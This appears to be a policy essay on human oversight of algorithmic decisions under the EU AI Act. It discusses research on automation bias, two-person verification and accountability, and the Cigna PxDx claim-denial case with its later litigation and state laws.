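### Green's argument that oversight rules do harm

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requirements for human oversight can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws.

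The first problem is that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence suggests they can't. People struggle to judge which outputs to reject, and explanations don't reliably help. Working conditions also make oversight harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The second flaw follows from the first. If a government agency would consider an algorithm too unreliable or controversial to use alone, adding a human reviewer can make it look acceptable without fixing it. The agency and the company that sold the algorithm can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, which makes the reviewer a moral crumple zone.

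Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The justification would then have to be open to public review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

His argument applies only partly to the AI Act. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their training data for bias and achieve suitable accuracy, so a human overseer isn't supposed to compensate for a system that fails those requirements. His first claim is also too broad if it means that people can't oversee AI at all. Swedish radiologists rejected many of their AI's warnings, and fact-checkers improved on Google's AI when they reviewed the sentences in which its confidence was lowest. But those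 reviewers had evidence to examine and a manageable share of the cases. The Act doesn't guarantee either one to an overseer at a bank, beyond the general duty to provide support.

### Designing for overseers who fail

Johann Laux agrees with Green that human overseers are unreliable, but he would keep them and plan for their failures by improving the institutions around them. His *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrows methods that democracies use to control officials. For example, overseers would serve limited terms and have to justify their decisions, which others could challenge.

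A bank could apply the same idea by planting errors. Airport security already tests screeners this way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose the bank mixed 50 wrong recommendations into an overseer's work each month, without letting any of them affect a real customer. If the overseer caught 20, the estimated hit rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That estimate would be rough, but better evidence than a training certificate. Articles 14 and 26 don't specifically require such a test.

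### Oversight as a way to contest a decision

The other reply is that a human overseer can be useful even if they rarely notice errors without help. *Better together* counts accountability and empathy, along with equal treatment, as parts of fairness. On this view, the applicant with the repaid debt benefits from having someone who can listen to her, examine her evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

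Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants, and its overseer notices and corrects 10 of the mistakes. Of the other 90 applicants, 20% ask for an explanation, and the overseer corrects the decision for 70% of those who ask. That adds about 13 corrections, raising the total from 10 to about 23. In this example, the overseer notices few errors alone but can correct most of those that applicants help to find.

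This works only if the bank passes her objection to a person who can reopen the case, which Article 86 doesn't require. It also doesn't help the 72 applicants who never ask. Applicants' ability to contest decisions is therefore a good reason to keep a human with the authority to change them, but it does little to justify a high error rate.

### Two people checking one match

The Act requires two overseers for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems compare people at a distance with a database, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

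The rule seems sensible because either person can stop a false match. If one checker missed 40% of false matches, two such checkers would together miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), provided their mistakes were unrelated.

Diffusion of responsibility can reduce this benefit. If each checker relaxed because of the other and caught only 40% of false matches, 36% would get through (0.6 × 0.6), which is hardly better than one careful checker. If each caught less than about 37%, two checkers would be worse than one. If both made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing even if neither relaxed.

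In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had students monitor an automated system either alone or in crews of two. Crews were as likely as individuals to fail to respond to a problem because the automation hadn't pointed it out (an omission error), and as likely to follow the automation's instruction when other information contradicted it (a commission error). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which is a reason to doubt that the awareness Article 14 calls for will be enough.

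The crews may have failed because each member relied on the other, in which case giving each person a separate task or hiding the first person's answer might help. Or both may have trusted the machine too much, in which case the second person would need other evidence, such as a better photograph of the suspect.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, looked more directly at how people inspect when they know that another inspector has already done the work. They had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half inspected boards that they believed a robot had already checked, with the robot's findings marked. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot had missed, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

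Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a group than alone. But the participants who followed the robot still examined almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. They seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. A company would not detect this by logging how long its overseers spent on each case.

The robot could still be worth having, even though people pay less attention when they follow it. People who worked alone found about 84% of the defects the robot missed, and people who followed the robot found about 66%. If these rates held for defects in general, a person with the robot would find more defects than a person alone whenever the robot caught more than about 53% of them.

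The word "separately" in Article 14 should help if deployers take it seriously, but under one of the Act's recitals it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not that the second formed a judgment before learning the first person's decision. To establish that, a deployer would have to hide the first person's answer from the second and occasionally plant a false match.

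### When answering for a decision improves it

Making people accountable can counteract diffusion of responsibility, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

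Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). Telling pilots that they were accountable had no clear effect, although those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more. Pilots presumably already know that they are accountable for a flight. Such a reminder may therefore do more for newcomers than for experienced staff, but the two studies differ in other ways too.

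Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) found that people think more carefully if they learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose view they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to give that answer, and those who have already decided tend to defend their decision.

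For a bank, this suggests reviewing a random sample of its overseers' decisions for accuracy, including the applications they approved, and telling the overseers about the review in advance. A manager known to dislike overrides would be the wrong person to do the review. Judging overseers by how many cases they finish would not help either.

### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of medical review. Spending three minutes on each request would have taken 15,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full-time for the two months.

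The process, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", checks each billed test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. According to ProPublica, the software flagged mismatches and the company's medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases. One denied 121,000 claims in two months.

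Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna's letter said it was not medically necessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

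The medical directors had full authority to reject the software's result, but they were overseers only in name because they did not have the patient's record and the pace left them no time to ask for it. Their signatures still made each denial look like a doctor's decision, which is close to what Green fears from oversight rules.

Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without using algorithms or AI. Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It also says in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*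 (2025), that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

This defence is partly reasonable. When a bill has the wrong code, a clear message and an easy way to resubmit may serve the patient better than a long review by a doctor. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the bills themselves. These points support letting software handle coding errors openly, but they don't justify presenting a judgment about medical need as a doctor's if the doctor barely made one.

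Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little to this argument, but it could matter in Europe. The AI Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Its list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance but doesn't specifically mention private insurers' decisions on claims. A process like PxDx might therefore need no human overseer under the Act.

### What courts and regulators have done since

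Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is necessary, and Cigna had argued that it met this requirement because its medical directors used the PxDx algorithm. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that the judge found this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contrary to the plan's plain language.

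The court has ruled only on whether the patients had made a plausible claim, not on whether Cigna broke the law. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. Patients can't easily challenge a process when they aren't sure it was used to decide their claims. An explanation like the one in Article 86, which has to describe the system's role, would help.

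Although the case began in 2023, it is still at an early stage. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, with arguments on that request continuing into March 2027. At the time, the trial was set for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

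Officials reacted sooner. In May 2023, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for its internal memos on whether PxDx was legal, and two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, ProPublica reported. The committee's chair said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people, appealed 20% of denials and won about 80% of those appeals, according to Becker's *Insurance commissioners eye Cigna following report of physicians denying claims*. ProPublica had examined a different part of Cigna's business. As with social media appeals, the figure also doesn't show how many of the uncontested denials were wrong.

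State legislatures have since tried to require genuine review. According to the American Medical Association, a 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on another source's recommendation. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, and Texas goes further by barring automated systems from making such a denial even in part.

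An insurer can easily satisfy a ban on "sole" reliance, at least technically, by adding a doctor who approves everything. Arizona's standard is better, but to check compliance an inspector would need records of what the doctor read and for how long. Those records would reveal a one-second review, but not the kind of inattention that Cymek and colleagues found.

Some newer laws give outsiders more to check. Washington requires insurers to report annually on denials that involved AI, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Insurers there must also tell the patient the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the denial, according to the National Law Review. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics for treatments that need permission in advance. These laws may not all survive, because a federal executive order from December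 2025 seeks to override most state regulation of AI, according to KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*.
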